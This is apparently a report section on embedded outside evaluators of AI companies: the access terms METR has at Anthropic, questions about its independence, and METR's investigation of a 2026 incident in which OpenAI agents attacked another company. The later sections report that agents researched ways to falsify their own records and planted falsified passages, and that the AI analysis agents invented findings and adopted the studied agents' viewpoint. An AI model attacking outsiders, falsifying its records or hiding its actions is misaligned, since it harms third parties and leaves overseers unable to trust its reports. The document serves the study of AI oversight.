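Outside evaluators of AI models often work with limited access, information and time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. As a remedy, companies have recently offered to let evaluators work inside them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared these embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

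On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-level access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Stating this aim comes close to accepting premise 3. Most of the terms below come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

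| Question | Terms for METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Who gets access? | Six METR employees, with company hardware and office space |
| What can they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see |
| What remains closed? | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
| Who controls access? | Anthropic, which chooses its evaluators |
| Who controls publication? | METR, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
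| Who pays? | METR, which takes no payment for risk assessments |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides. METR said it would openly describe the limits of its work in its report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Only METR has employee-level access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical part of Anthropic's risk report, is on the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators do narrower work and need the company's approval to publish.

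METR is funded by donations, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its funding update. Anthropic, by contrast, directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, while conceding that pooled or government money would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

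Refusing payment doesn't make METR fully independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The last objection is the most serious, because a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and it acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that this had influenced some judgement calls, such as how hard to resist redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, though it stood by its conclusions.

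Access to OpenAI has been more restrictive. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, whose company-issued devices never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but they had agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

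An evaluator embedded in a company depends much less on the company for information, as long as the company lets it stay. Embedding does less to help people outside the company and the evaluator. METR's assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research shows the problem, although an Anthropic co-founder quoted by ETV Bharat described that assessment as separate from the embedding programme. Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

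### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The best test so far of what outsiders can find out is METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed in advance on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test contributed to the incident. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

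METR had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and couldn't run the main model involved. It worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning, all of which OpenAI supplied. It also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

At first METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This resembles a bank choosing which loan files its examiner will read. After METR pointed out the limitation in a draft, OpenAI invited it back and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts from a much simpler search. METR then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the messages. The check required little knowledge of how the models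 worked, and it let METR measure how complete the data were instead of relying on OpenAI's assurance that they were nearly complete.

With these data, METR could establish roughly how many agents took part, how they communicated, how the attack developed and what seemed to motivate it. It also reported that some agents had researched ways to falsify their own records, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages. It couldn't rule out that agents had altered or deleted other records before OpenAI copied them, and it didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

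METR remained most dependent on OpenAI for tools. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each contained only two million, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript and about 70 working years for all of them. METR instead used the free credits mentioned earlier to have AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, copies of which had taken part in the attack.

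Those analysis agents made errors that METR didn't notice for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and one failed to say clearly that an act of deception was malicious. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed. It tried to check their work by hand, but they had written well over a thousand pages, and much of it was hard to interpret without reading long stretches of the original records.

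METR still thought the investigation would have been impossible without AI in the time available. A legal power to demand records could have widened the seven questions and given the investigators more than six days. It would also have given them more to read, and they would still have needed an AI system they trusted to read it.
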